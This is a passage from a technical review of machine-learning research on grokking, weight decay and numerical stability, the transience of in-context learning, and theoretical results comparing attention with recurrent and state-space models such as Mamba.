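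Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They minimized training loss at different fixed norms, rescaling the network's weights to the chosen norm after every step. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. Test loss was lowest in a middle range and rose on both sides. Above that range, a network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

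A network that starts with a large norm soon reaches a nearby solution that fits the training set. The training loss then has almost no slope, so weight decay causes most of the remaining movement. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The norm therefore shrinks from its starting value w₀ to the middle range w_c after about

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

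steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, halving the norm takes about 690 steps. With λ = 0.1 it takes about 6,900, although the network still fits its training set as quickly as before. If the shrinking starts to raise the training loss, the gradient pushes back, and the network drifts towards solutions that fit the same examples with smaller weights. In these experiments, those are the solutions that generalize.

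The formula fit the results of small experiments well. Liu and colleagues trained a student MLP to imitate a teacher MLP from 100 examples. When they doubled the student's starting weights, it didn't generalize without weight decay, generalized late with a little, and generalized sooner with more. When they halved the starting weights, it generalized quickly at every weight decay. For a one-layer transformer on modular addition, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude.

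On MNIST, the relation held only for weight decays between about 0.1 and 1. With less weight decay, the MLP generalized sooner than the formula predicts. The network for molecules grokked even with no weight decay. Liu and colleagues suggest that training itself has a weak regularizing effect.

Modular arithmetic produces grokking even with standard starting weights. One explanation is that a network starts with random embeddings and must memorize each pair of numbers separately, which takes large weights, while a network with well-organized embeddings needs much smaller ones. In a transformer trained on this task, the weight norm rose during memorization, then fell below its starting value as the network generalized. Holding the norm at 80% of the usual starting value throughout training made training and test accuracy rise almost together. The transformer still had its attention layers,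 so attention alone does not produce the delay between memorization and generalization.

The experiments show that grokking can occur on ordinary data, but not that it occurs in normal practice. Liu and colleagues call the enlarged weights a bit artificial.

### Too little and too much weight decay

Weight decay can also be too strong. Verma found three regimes in small transformers trained on addition modulo 97. Below a weight decay of about 0.016, the transformers memorized the training pairs and almost never generalized within the time limit. Between 0.1 and 2.0, roughly 90% to 100% of runs grokked. At 10, they collapsed, and every attention head produced exactly the same pattern.

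Within the middle regime, a 20-fold increase in weight decay cuts the time to grok 13-fold, from 1,090 epochs to 83, whereas Liu and colleagues' formula predicts a 20-fold fall. The two results may still agree, because the time to grok includes the time to fit the training set, which depends little on weight decay. If fitting takes about 30 epochs, the remaining time falls 20-fold, from 1,060 epochs to 53.

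The regimes depend on model size. At a weight decay of 1.0, the small transformer grokked reliably, but one about a hundred times larger, with 85 million parameters, collapsed by epoch 3,000.

Generalization can also disappear after a network has grokked. Verma trained 20 small transformers for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four weight decays. At a weight decay of 0.1, all five kept their accuracy, compared with four at 0.5, three at 1.0 and four at 2.0. In one run at 1.0, test accuracy fell to 46%. Five runs per setting are too few to show which weight decay best preserves generalization.

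### Numerical errors that stop grokking

Some networks grok without weight decay, including Gromov's MLP and the transformer in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Many others memorize their training set but never generalize without it. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace many of these failures to rounding errors in the loss.

Classifiers usually minimize the cross-entropy loss:

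loss = −log( exp(z_y) / Σₖ exp(zₖ) )

Here zₖ is the network's score for answer k, and y is the correct answer. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. MLPs also use this softmax, which is separate from the one inside attention.

Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower this loss without learning anything new by scaling up all its scores by the same factor. With two possible answers, scores of 2 and 0 give the correct one a probability of 88%, and scores of 4 and 0 give it 98%. In many networks, scaling up the weights also scales up the scores. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorization the gradient points largely in the direction that scales up the weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached 0.9, where 1 would mean they were identical.

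The scores keep growing until the computer can no longer represent the differences. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. When the correct score leads all the others by more than about 16, the other answers therefore no longer change the softmax sum. The loss and the gradient for the correct answer then become exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

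They tested the explanation on an MLP with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 without regularization. With a fairly large training set, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when softmax collapse set in. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse set in before test accuracy improved at all, so the run looked like pure memorization.

Using 64-bit arithmetic for the softmax postponed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. But the scores keep growing, and the same error occurs once one score leads the others by about 36.

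Their second remedy, StableMax, replaces exp(x) in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

A score of 16 then counts 17 times as much as a score of 0, instead of about nine million times. With this change alone, the MLP grokked on 40% of the table without any regularization. Its weight norm grew substantially as it grokked, so grokking does not require a shrinking norm. Liu and colleagues' mechanism is therefore not the only route from memorization to generalization.

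The third remedy changes the optimizer. If w is the vector of weights and g the gradient, each update uses only

g − (w·g / w·w) w

which is the part of the gradient at right angles to the weights. The network can no longer lower its loss just by scaling them up. This removed the delay as well as the collapse. A transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no weight decay.

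These results suggest that weight decay helps by opposing the growth that delays learning and eventually stops it. They also help explain Gromov's result. Gromov's network minimized the squared error, which rises again when a score overshoots its target, so training does not push scores to grow without limit. Squared error is not always sufficient, however, since Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings.

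### Dropout and other kinds of regularization

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, obtained grokking in a transformer with weight decay set to zero. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for addition modulo 97. Training accuracy reached 100% at around epoch 1,000, and test accuracy rose much later. Over that time the training loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002, so the network was still learning from examples it already got right.

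The transformer was still regularized with dropout, which set a random 10% of its internal values to zero at each training step. The run therefore shows that a transformer can grok without weight decay, but not that it can grok without any regularization. Prieto and colleagues' StableMax runs are better evidence for that stronger claim.

Tian and colleagues then kept all these settings and changed only which pairs were in the training set, always putting (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split between training and test data. The transformer never generalized in ten runs with different splits. A random half of the table contains at least one ordering of about 75% of the sums, but the symmetric half contains only 50%, about as many as a random 30% of the table, so it carries less information.

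They conclude that the data and the architecture are the primary cause of grokking, and that settings such as weight decay are secondary. Their experiment shows that the right settings are not sufficient for grokking, but it doesn't establish which cause matters more, because Liu and colleagues removed grokking by changing only the weight norm. Delayed generalization seems to need both a training set that is easy to memorize and a training procedure that moves away from the memorized solution slowly.

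Other penalties can take the place of weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained an MLP on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97 with three different penalties. The first was the usual penalty on squared weights. The second, the ℓ1 norm, adds up the absolute values of the weights and favours solutions with many zero weights. The third, the nuclear norm, favours weight matrices whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns.

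All three produced grokking, and a weaker penalty or a lower learning rate lengthened the delay in each case. Under the ℓ1 penalty, the ordinary weight norm grew even as the network generalized, which agrees with Prieto and colleagues' finding.

However, the penalty has to suit the task. Suppose a model must recover two hidden numbers, 1 and 0, given only that twice the first plus the second equals 2. The ℓ1 penalty selects the correct pair, because 1 and 0 have the smallest sum of absolute values. A penalty on squares selects 0.8 and 0.4, which also fit the equation but are wrong. Notsawo and colleagues found the same problem in larger versions of this task. Weight decay alone, which penalizes squares, caused an abrupt change in the test error, but the model did not generalize.

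Regularization can also delay generalization. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) reports that networks generalized late, in a way that resembled grokking, when training penalized flat solutions, meaning those whose loss barely changes when the weights change slightly. This happened even with architectures and data that do not normally produce grokking.

### In-context learning can fade

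In Chan and colleagues' character task, in-context learning looked stable when every training sequence was bursty, but they stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of 12-layer transformer for up to 50 million steps. Their test of in-context learning reused characters from training but randomly relabelled them 0 or 1 in every sequence, so memorized labels did not help. Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then declined, while the network slowly got better at recalling labels from its weights. The training loss kept falling, so monitoring it would not have revealed the decline.

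Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade when some sequences could be solved only from memory. In this experiment, the context always contained the answer, so the task did not obviously require memorization. Ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain the fading, because the task allows about 10²⁷ different sequences and the same one would hardly ever appear twice in training.

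Singh, Chan and colleagues found that several changes postponed the decline. With 12,800 characters instead of 1,600, in-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly. Widening the network had the same effect, but deepening it did not. A moderately skewed distribution of characters also delayed the peak and slowed the decline. When they replaced the images with vectors for words and word fragments from Meta's Llama language models, in-context learning was harder to obtain, and it faded whenever it appeared.

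Regularization was the most effective way to stop in-context learning from fading. It added the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a small constant, to the loss. At suitable values of this constant, in-context learning did not decline at all during the experiment, which suggests that it requires smaller weights than memorizing does. Above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, and the network did not learn to recall labels from its weights either. Even at the best values, regularization kept the network from memorizing much, if anything, and language models need both abilities.

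They also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. In-context learning still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers, but faded less when they applied it to the MLP layers or to the network that processes the images. They take this as evidence that the memorized labels are stored mostly in those parts and displace in-context learning as they accumulate. They ran each setting only twice, and none of the networks was a language model.

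### The strategy that replaces in-context learning

The fading does not require MLP layers, because it also happens in a transformer without them. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used two attention layers and a simpler task, with two labelled images followed by a query. The network's final strategy was a mixture of in-context and in-weights learning.

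Suppose that character X always has the label 24 in training and character Y the label 25. A test sequence swaps them:

X 25, Y 24, X ?

Early in training, the transformer mostly answered 25, as a network that learns from the context would. Later it answered 24, the label from training, but it needed that label to appear in the context. When the correct label was missing from the context, its accuracy across all 12,800 labels was about 0.08%. When the label was present but next to the wrong image, the transformer chose correctly between the two labels in the context 98.7% of the time. It had learned to look through the context for a label that it associated with the query, a strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning.

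In both strategies, the second attention layer finds a label in the context and copies it. During in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows it, so the second layer can find the label next to a matching image. In the later strategy, each label's position attends to itself in the first layer, and the second layer finds the label that belongs to the query.

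Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues combined layers from different points in one training run. After the early phase of training, replacing the second layer with its final version made little difference. Freezing the first layer stopped the shift from one strategy to the other. The shift therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer.

The shared second layer helps in-context learning to form. When the labels changed from sequence to sequence, only in-context learning could solve the task, and the network learned very slowly. When the researchers gave it the final second layer from the ordinary run, it learned quickly. So in-context learning emerged more easily when the strategy that later replaced it was also available.

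Another network was trained only on sequences that the later strategy could solve. Reusing its second layer helped in-context learning if the layer was taken after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences, but not if it was taken earlier or later. A network that had fully learned the later strategy did not develop in-context learning when switched to ordinary data.

A small mathematical model reproduces this sequence of events. It has four vectors, a, b, c and d, and training adjusts them to minimize

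(‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) × ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + κ‖ad‖²

The starred vectors are the correct values, and abc stands for the tensor product, which contains every product of one entry from each vector. Learning a, b and c represents in-context learning, and learning d, b and c represents the later strategy. Both strategies need b and c, so progress on one helps the other. The last term penalizes a and d for being nonzero at the same time. In the simulation, d has 160 entries and a has 20, so a is faster to learn. But μ gives in-context learning a small loss that remains even when a, b and c are perfect. The model therefore learns a first, then learns d while a returns to zero.

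With μ = 0, the model keeps a. This suggested that in-context learning would persist in a real network if it solved the task as well as the later strategy does. It probably does worse because it has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, while the later strategy matches the query to a fixed label. When Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues put the exact query image in the context, in-context learning persisted in the small transformer. It also showed no decline in a 12-layer transformer with MLP layers, although it had not completely faded in the comparison run either.

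The details of the later strategy may not apply to other networks. When the researchers added MLP layers and used only five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and then came back, so even a long run may end before the network reaches its final state. Lee and colleagues also saw in-context learning fade in recurrent networks and in Hyena. Those models have no attention heads, so two strategies sharing an attention layer can't be the general cause of transience, though competition between strategies still might be.

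### Longer training has opposite effects

Longer training brings a solution that works on new examples in grokking, but in transience it can remove the strategy that still works when the labels change. Singh, Chan and colleagues describe transience as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. In both cases, the network's method changes when it already performs almost perfectly on its training data, and its training loss keeps falling during the change.

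Weight decay favours the more general strategy in both modular arithmetic and the character task, probably because that strategy needs smaller weights. Without it, a memorizing network in modular arithmetic may keep memorizing or generalize very slowly, whereas in the character task the training loss favours the less flexible strategy, because matching two different drawings is never quite perfect.

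Grokking is also easier to notice than the loss of in-context learning, because it shows up directly in test accuracy. In the character task, an ordinary test set with new sequences of familiar characters would not reveal the loss, since the model can answer correctly using either the context or memorized labels. Only a test with labels that differ from those in training would reveal it. Singh, Chan and colleagues warn that developers who train small language models for much longer than usual could lose in-context learning without noticing, though the researchers had not observed this in a language model.

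### Why settings do not transfer between architectures

These experiments show that changes in training can create, remove or reverse grokking and in-context learning while the architecture stays the same. They can't measure how much attention contributes, because the best weight decay and learning rate differ between architectures, as runs by Verma and by Okpekpe and Orvieto showed.

Starting weights raise the same problem, because the "standard" ones differ between architectures. Liu and colleagues used a different network for each of their three ordinary datasets, so their results also can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate, weight decay and starting weights separately for each architecture and give each the same number of trials.

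Prieto and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by testing their remedies on both an MLP and a transformer. They found that both could grok without weight decay. The two studies that examined why in-context learning can be transient used only transformers, so they do not show whether regularization would also preserve it in the recurrent networks that lost it.

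## What has been proved about attention, fixed memory and delayed generalization

A network that fails in an experiment might have succeeded with a better learning rate or a different width. A theorem can rule that out, but only for models that meet its assumptions. Some theorems about in-context learning concern what an architecture can do with the best possible weights, which training may never find. Others show that training does find suitable weights, but usually for models much simpler than those used in practice.

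### The memory needed to copy a text

The strongest theoretical case for attention is about copying. The proof in the Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* covers any model that reads one token at a time into a memory with a finite number of states. This includes LSTMs, Mamba and linear attention, whatever their depth or number of weights. The model reads L random tokens from a vocabulary of D tokens and must then repeat them.

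The proof is a counting argument. When the model begins its answer, all it has kept of the input is in its memory. If two inputs leave the memory in the same state, the model gives the same answer to both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. A memory of b bits has 2^b states, so the model can copy at most 2^b of the D^L possible inputs, and its chance of a perfect copy is at most

2^b / D^L

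Reliably copying L tokens from a vocabulary of size D therefore takes about L × log₂ D bits of memory. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 1,000 × 15.6, or about 15,600 bits. Each missing bit halves the best possible success rate, so a model whose memory is ten bits too small succeeds at most about once in 1,000 tries. A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the input.

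But 15,600 bits fit into about 490 ordinary 32-bit numbers, so the limit matters only for long inputs or small memories. In the Kempner Institute's main training experiment, the models had to copy up to 300 random letters, which takes about 1,400 bits, or 45 such numbers. Transformers learned this from about 100 times fewer examples than the best recurrent models. The theorem can't explain that gap, since the recurrent models had far more memory than they needed. Okpekpe and Orvieto's results suggest that part of the gap comes from the learning rate and the shape of the network.

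A second theorem shows that a small transformer can use attention to copy its input. For any n, there is a two-layer transformer whose error is below the chance that the input contains the same run of n tokens twice. The first layer collects the last n tokens at each position. The second finds where the same n tokens occurred earlier and copies the token that came next. For 300 random letters and n = 5, the chance of a repeated run is below 300²/26⁵, or about 0.8%.

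This proves only that suitable weights exist, but trained transformers seem to use a similar method. When the researchers planted duplicate runs of tokens in the input, one transformer's accuracy held up for runs of up to four tokens but fell for longer ones.

### Why this does not limit all in-context learning

The counting argument applies when the model may have to reproduce any part of a random input, but many tasks require less. In another experiment, the Kempner Institute's researchers gave models a text and a short key, and asked for the tokens that followed the key in the text. Recurrent models did poorly on texts longer than those in training when the key came after the text, but handled longer texts perfectly when the key came first, because they only had to store the key and detect it in the text.

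In-context regression also needs little memory. The formula for ridge regression uses the examples only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, which are sums over examples. If each input has eight numbers, XᵀX has 36 distinct entries and Xᵀy has eight. A model that keeps these 44 running sums has enough information to make the best possible prediction, however many examples it has seen. So although a fixed memory limits exact recall of long inputs, a model with one can still learn a rule from them.

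### Recall with several queries

Language models often have to look things up in a text but rarely have to copy all of it. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, studied associative recall with several queries in one input. For example, given A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, a model should answer the queries A, C, F, E and B with 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

They compared attention with gated convolutions, a family in which they include H3, Hyena, RWKV and RetNet. A basic layer of this kind computes

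(uW + b₁) ⊙ (h ∗ u + b₂)

where u is the input and W, b₁, b₂ and h come from training. The convolution h ∗ u is a weighted sum over earlier positions, and each weight depends only on how far back the position is. A token ten positions back gets the same weight in every text. This suits recall badly, because the matching key can be at any distance.

Arora and colleagues proved that attention can solve the task with a fixed number of layers and a number of weights that does not depend on the input's length. The proof also works without the softmax, so it does not show that standard attention has an advantage over linear attention. For gated convolutions, they proved that a number of weights roughly proportional to the input's length is enough.

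This second result shows that a gated convolution of that size suffices, but a smaller one might too. The evidence that gated convolutions need to grow with the input is experimental. In two-layer models, attention solved the task at every length up to 512 with a width of 64, while the gated convolutions passed 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the length of the input. The experiment tried only four learning rates per architecture, so poor tuning may explain some of the failures.

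A further theorem suggests that the convolutions lack weights that depend on the content of the input. With such weights, a fixed number of layers is enough, provided that matches occur at a limited number of distances. Arora and colleagues tested this by programming the weights to respond to repeated tokens, and the convolutional model then needed almost no extra width for longer inputs. Attention is another way to get content-dependent weights, but this model did not use it.

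Recall also matters in ordinary text. Arora and colleagues trained language models with 70 to 360 million weights on the same data, and those with attention predicted text better than those without. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that completed a word pair that had already appeared in the context and was fairly rare in training, though these were only 6.4% of all tokens.

### How a trained Mamba does regression

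The results above concern what models can represent. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* that a one-layer Mamba learns through training to solve a linear regression task in context. The model sees N examples that share a hidden vector w of d numbers, then predicts y = w·x for a new x.

The trained model keeps an estimate s of w, which starts at zero. It updates the estimate after each example by

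s_new = α s_old + (1 − α) β y x

and answers the query by taking the dot product of s with the new x. Each step shrinks the old estimate slightly and adds a small multiple of yx.

This works because the average of yx is w when the inputs have random, independent entries of variance 1. Suppose w = (2, −1). The input (1, 1) gives y = 1, so yx = (1, 1). The input (1, −1) gives y = 3, so yx = (3, −3). Their average is (2, −1), which is w.

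Jiang and colleagues describe this as a variant of online gradient descent, because the model takes a small step after each example. Unlike in the usual version, the step does not depend on how wrong the current estimate was. Earlier proofs showed that simplified transformers instead average all the yx with equal weight. In the Mamba model, α^N = 1/2, so the oldest example counts about half as much as the newest. The error bound falls in proportion to 1/N in both cases, so the two architectures differ here more in mechanism than in performance.

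The theorem needs strong assumptions. The inputs are Gaussian, the answers have no noise, and the parameters that control forgetting are fixed at values chosen to suit N. The memory must also have on the order of d² numbers per channel, and training uses the exact average loss over all possible prompts.

The proved method is also far from the best one. Its loss, half the squared error, is at most 3d(d + 1)/(2N). With d = 8 and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.11, compared with 4 for always answering zero. With fewer than 27 examples, the bound exceeds 4, even though eight examples without noise are enough to solve for w exactly. The best multi-layer Mamba in Lee and colleagues' experiments matched ridge regression, so it must have learned something better than this average.

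Jiang and colleagues also argue that S4, an older state-space model, cannot learn in context, because the weights it gives to earlier inputs are the same for every task. This is true of a single S4 layer, but in Lee and colleagues' experiments, S4 networks with several layers and non-linear steps between them learned the easier tasks in context.

### Extracting a direction from non-linear answers

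An average of yx can fail completely when y is a non-linear function of the input. Suppose that y = z³ − 3z, where z is the component of x along a hidden direction and follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Then z determines y exactly, but y is uncorrelated with both z and z². However, y² is correlated with z², so a model can find the direction if it first transforms y.

Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025), in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, proved that Mamba's gates can supply such a transformation. A gate multiplies each example's contribution by a non-linear function of its y, which lets the model extract the hidden direction from the examples in the prompt. Mamba needs fewer examples than linear transformers do in earlier proofs, and a number comparable to that for transformers with softmax attention.

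The training procedure in the proof is artificial. It takes a single gradient step on the Mamba layer and then fits an MLP to the layer's output, and the inputs already include all products of two entries of x. Still, the proof shows that a recurrent model can do more than average its examples.

### How Mamba counts transitions

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next token depends only on the current one. If each sequence has its own transition probabilities, a model has to estimate them from the context. The best estimate for two tokens is

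(nⱼ + β) / (n + 2β)

where n is how often the current token has appeared before, and nⱼ is how often token j came next. The constant β depends on how the probabilities were drawn. It also keeps the estimate above zero for a transition that has not yet occurred.

In the sequence 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0, the last token is 0, and earlier zeros were followed by 1 three times and by 0 once. With β = 1, the estimated probability of a 1 coming next is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3.

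Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, found that a one-layer Mamba learns this estimator almost exactly. They proved that a simplified version can represent it, using three steps:

1. A convolution combines each token with the one before it, so the model can tell a transition from 0 to 1 from a transition from 1 to 1.
2. The memory adds each transition to a table of counts. Its decay factor stays at about 1, so it forgets nothing.
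3. The current token selects its own row of the table, and the last layer turns the counts in that row into probabilities.

The theorem does not cover training, but the weights of trained models matched the construction. A stripped-down Mamba succeeded as long as it kept the convolution, while a full Mamba failed without it. When the researchers added a token that marked a switch to a new chain, the trained model set its decay factor to zero at that token and started counting again.

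A one-layer transformer failed on the original task, but a two-layer one came close to the best estimate. The transformer needs one attention layer to combine neighbouring tokens and another to find matches. Mamba's convolution combines neighbouring tokens within a single layer. This agrees with Okpekpe and Orvieto's finding that a convolution fixed a one-layer attention model's failure on recall.

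The advantage reverses when the next token depends on several previous ones. If there are two possible tokens and the next one depends on the last k, there are 2^k contexts to count, or 1,024 for k = 10. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that any recurrent model's memory must grow at least in proportion to 2^k to match the best estimate closely on long sequences. The best known transformer construction has three layers and a width that grows only in proportion to k, because it can attend to earlier tokens instead of storing a table of counts.

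### Correlated examples shorten the context

Most of these theorems assume that the examples in a prompt are independent, while neighbouring parts of a text usually resemble each other. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out the effect on in-context regression with linear attention. If the examples are correlated with each other but not with the query, a prompt of ℓ examples is worth only

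ℓ_eff = (1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ) × ℓ

independent ones. Here ρ is the variance of the noise in the answers, and k₂ measures the correlation between examples. For each example, add up its squared correlations with every example in the prompt, including itself; k₂ is the average of these sums. Independent examples have k₂ = 1, and the formula then gives ℓ_eff = ℓ.

If the correlation between two examples m positions apart is e^(−m/5), neighbours have a correlation of 0.82 and examples ten positions apart have 0.14. In a long prompt, k₂ is about 5. With ρ = 0.25, the factor is 1.25/5.25, so 100 examples are worth about 24 independent ones. With ρ = 1, they are worth about 33. Correlation does less harm when the answers are noisy, because the noise is independent between examples and averaging over similar inputs still reduces it.

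The derivation assumes that the number of examples and the size of the inputs grow together, and that correlations extend over only a small part of the prompt. In simulations, the formula also approximated standard transformers well.

The architecture starts to matter when the query is also correlated with the examples. The examples just before the query then resemble it, and their answers are close to the correct one. Every model Letey and colleagues tested did better in this case, but linear attention improved modestly and softmax attention improved much more.

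Their explanation is that softmax attention can concentrate on the examples most similar to the query, while linear attention compresses all the examples into the same summary whatever the query is. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so two examples with scores of 4 and 1 get weights in a ratio of e³, or about 20, to 1. If the weights were proportional to the scores, the ratio would be 4 to 1.

This part has been measured and has a plausible explanation, but it has not been proved. It means that the benefit of softmax attention depends on the data, so an experiment with independent examples, like most of those on regression, could miss much of that benefit.

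### Lazy and rich training

Most theories of grokking concern the training process and leave the architecture fairly open. A common one divides training into a "lazy" and a "rich" phase. In the lazy phase the weights change so little, relative to their starting values, that the output is almost a linear function of the change:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ stands for the weights, θ₀ for their starting values and ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients at θ₀. With enough weights, it can fit the training set using these features, even if they are nearly random and don't suit the task. In the rich phase, the features change.

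Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a network groks when it fits the training data in the lazy phase and learns useful features only later. They gave three conditions for grokking. The starting features must suit the task poorly, the network must start in the lazy phase, and the training set must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that test loss falls with training loss.

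These conditions fit many of the experiments. Power and colleagues saw long delays only in a middle range of training-set sizes. The enlarged starting weights that Liu and colleagues used would put a network in the lazy phase. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for studying simplified linear networks first, lists ways to start in the rich phase instead, such as smaller starting weights or larger target values. According to the paper, Kumar and colleagues found that such changes remove the delay.

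Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that delayed generalization occurs in several settings with large starting weights and small weight decay. Many solutions fit the training data, and the optimizer's bias determines which one it reaches. Early in training, the bias leads to a solution that overfits. The effect of weight decay is small at first but accumulates, and eventually moves the network to a solution that generalizes. Lyu and colleagues add that other late biases could have a similar effect without weight decay, though the transition would be less sharp.

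*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the same sequence geometrically. The solutions with zero training loss form a connected surface in the space of weights. Training quickly reaches this surface near the lazy solution, then drifts slowly along it towards smaller weights. Prieto and colleagues' MLP does not fit this account, because its weights grew as it grokked.

### Leftover error as the cause of feature learning

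The lazy-to-rich theory leaves open why features keep changing once the network fits its training data. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, attribute this to the small error that weight decay leaves behind. They separate the correct output into components. Each component has a strength Λ, which measures how readily the current features let the network change that part of its output. If the features stay fixed, the fraction of a component that remains as error after fitting is

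Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

where λ is the weight decay, suitably scaled. D describes how the output grows with the weights. For an MLP with one hidden layer and no constant terms, D = 2, because doubling every weight multiplies the output by four.

With λ = 0.01, a component of strength 2 keeps an error of about 1%, and one of strength 0.02 keeps 50%. The network can still classify its training examples correctly, because the correct answer only has to score highest. But the remaining error is concentrated in the components the features represent worst.

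In the second step, this error changes the features. For a component the task requires, the error increases Λ while weight decay reduces it, and Λ settles at a positive value. The other components fade. Λ grows smoothly, but test accuracy can jump because a prediction becomes correct only when the correct answer's score exceeds all others. This may happen for many test examples at about the same time.

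The speed of the whole process is proportional to ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay, so halving either should double the delay. With too much weight decay, Λ never gets large enough for the network to generalize, and with still more, the network cannot fit its training set. Verma's transformers also collapsed at very high weight decay.

Pracher and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 23 by training 7,560 MLPs across a grid of learning rates and weight decays. As predicted, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, and the boundaries between memorizing, grokking and failing had the expected shape.

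The mechanism is less well supported than the timing. The second step follows one component at a time and relies on the assumption that error in a component strengthens it at a constant rate. Liu and colleagues had derived the same dependence on ηλ from shrinking weights alone. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that Xu and colleagues (2026) proved grokking in ridge regression, where the features never change, and that fixed-feature models can show the same timing.

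A linear model can grok when it has more weights than training examples, because some combinations of weights then have no effect on its training predictions. If these combinations start out large, they make predictions on new inputs inaccurate until weight decay shrinks them, which takes time proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient.

Gromov's MLP grokked without weight decay, which is a problem for the theory because its formula then gives a leftover error of zero. Error that training has not yet removed might play the same role, but the theorem does not cover that case.

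None of these grokking proofs relies on attention. Pracher and colleagues' theorems exclude standard transformers, because attention, layer normalization and constant terms all break the scaling rule that defines D. But Pracher and colleagues also trained 1,890 one-block transformers, which showed the same regimes and the same dependence on ηλ. Kumar and colleagues also experimented with one-layer transformers. The theories therefore explain how grokking can occur without attention, but they don't establish whether attention lengthens or shortens the delay.

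### In-context learning as a race

The closest thing to a shared theory of in-context learning and grokking treats training as a competition between memorizing and generalizing. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) develops this theory for in-context learning, using a simplified version of Chan and colleagues' character task. Each of K items has a permanent label of +1 or −1. A prompt contains 100 labelled items and then repeats one of them as the query. The network is a one-layer transformer and, as in the original task, it can use either the context or memorized labels.

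The transformer memorized when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items and learned in context when there were far more. MLPs trained separately kept memorizing at up to 50,000 items, which suggests that the transformer had not run out of room for more labels. Nguyen and Reddy's explanation is that memorizing takes longer when there are more items, so in-context learning develops first.

In their mathematical model, the MLP memorizes, attention reads the context, and the two add their scores. Two numbers describe attention. β is how strongly the query attends to its match, and w is how much the retrieved label counts. Early in training they grow according to

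dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)
dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

where N is the number of items in the context and c₂ is between 0 and 1. The important factor is c₁, the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls as the MLP memorizes. Since it multiplies both equations, memorization slows in-context learning down, and if the MLP memorizes everything first, in-context learning never forms.

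The time to learn in context grows in proportion to the context length, N. Nguyen and Reddy measured the time to memorize K items and found it roughly proportional to K^0.7. The two times are equal when K is proportional to N^1.43, so the number of items at which in-context learning takes over should rise about 2.7-fold when the context length doubles. They measured an exponent of 1.41 in the transformer, close to the predicted 1.43.

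Muşat and colleagues' proof gave N² for induction heads. This differs from Nguyen and Reddy's result, probably because the tasks differ. In Nguyen and Reddy's prompts, each token already contains both the item and its label, so the network does not have to learn to connect them.

The model also explains why identical training can give opposite results. Small differences in the starting value of β have an exponential effect on the time to learn in context. Near the threshold, most of about 250 runs with different random starts either learned in context fairly early or never did.

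After in-context learning becomes dominant, the network continues to memorize labels very slowly. If regularization is stronger on attention than on the MLP, the network eventually relies on the memorized labels and in-context learning declines. Singh, Chan and colleagues found that regularizing the whole network preserved in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy's model does not directly account for this result, and they note that the effects of uniform regularization are hard to separate.

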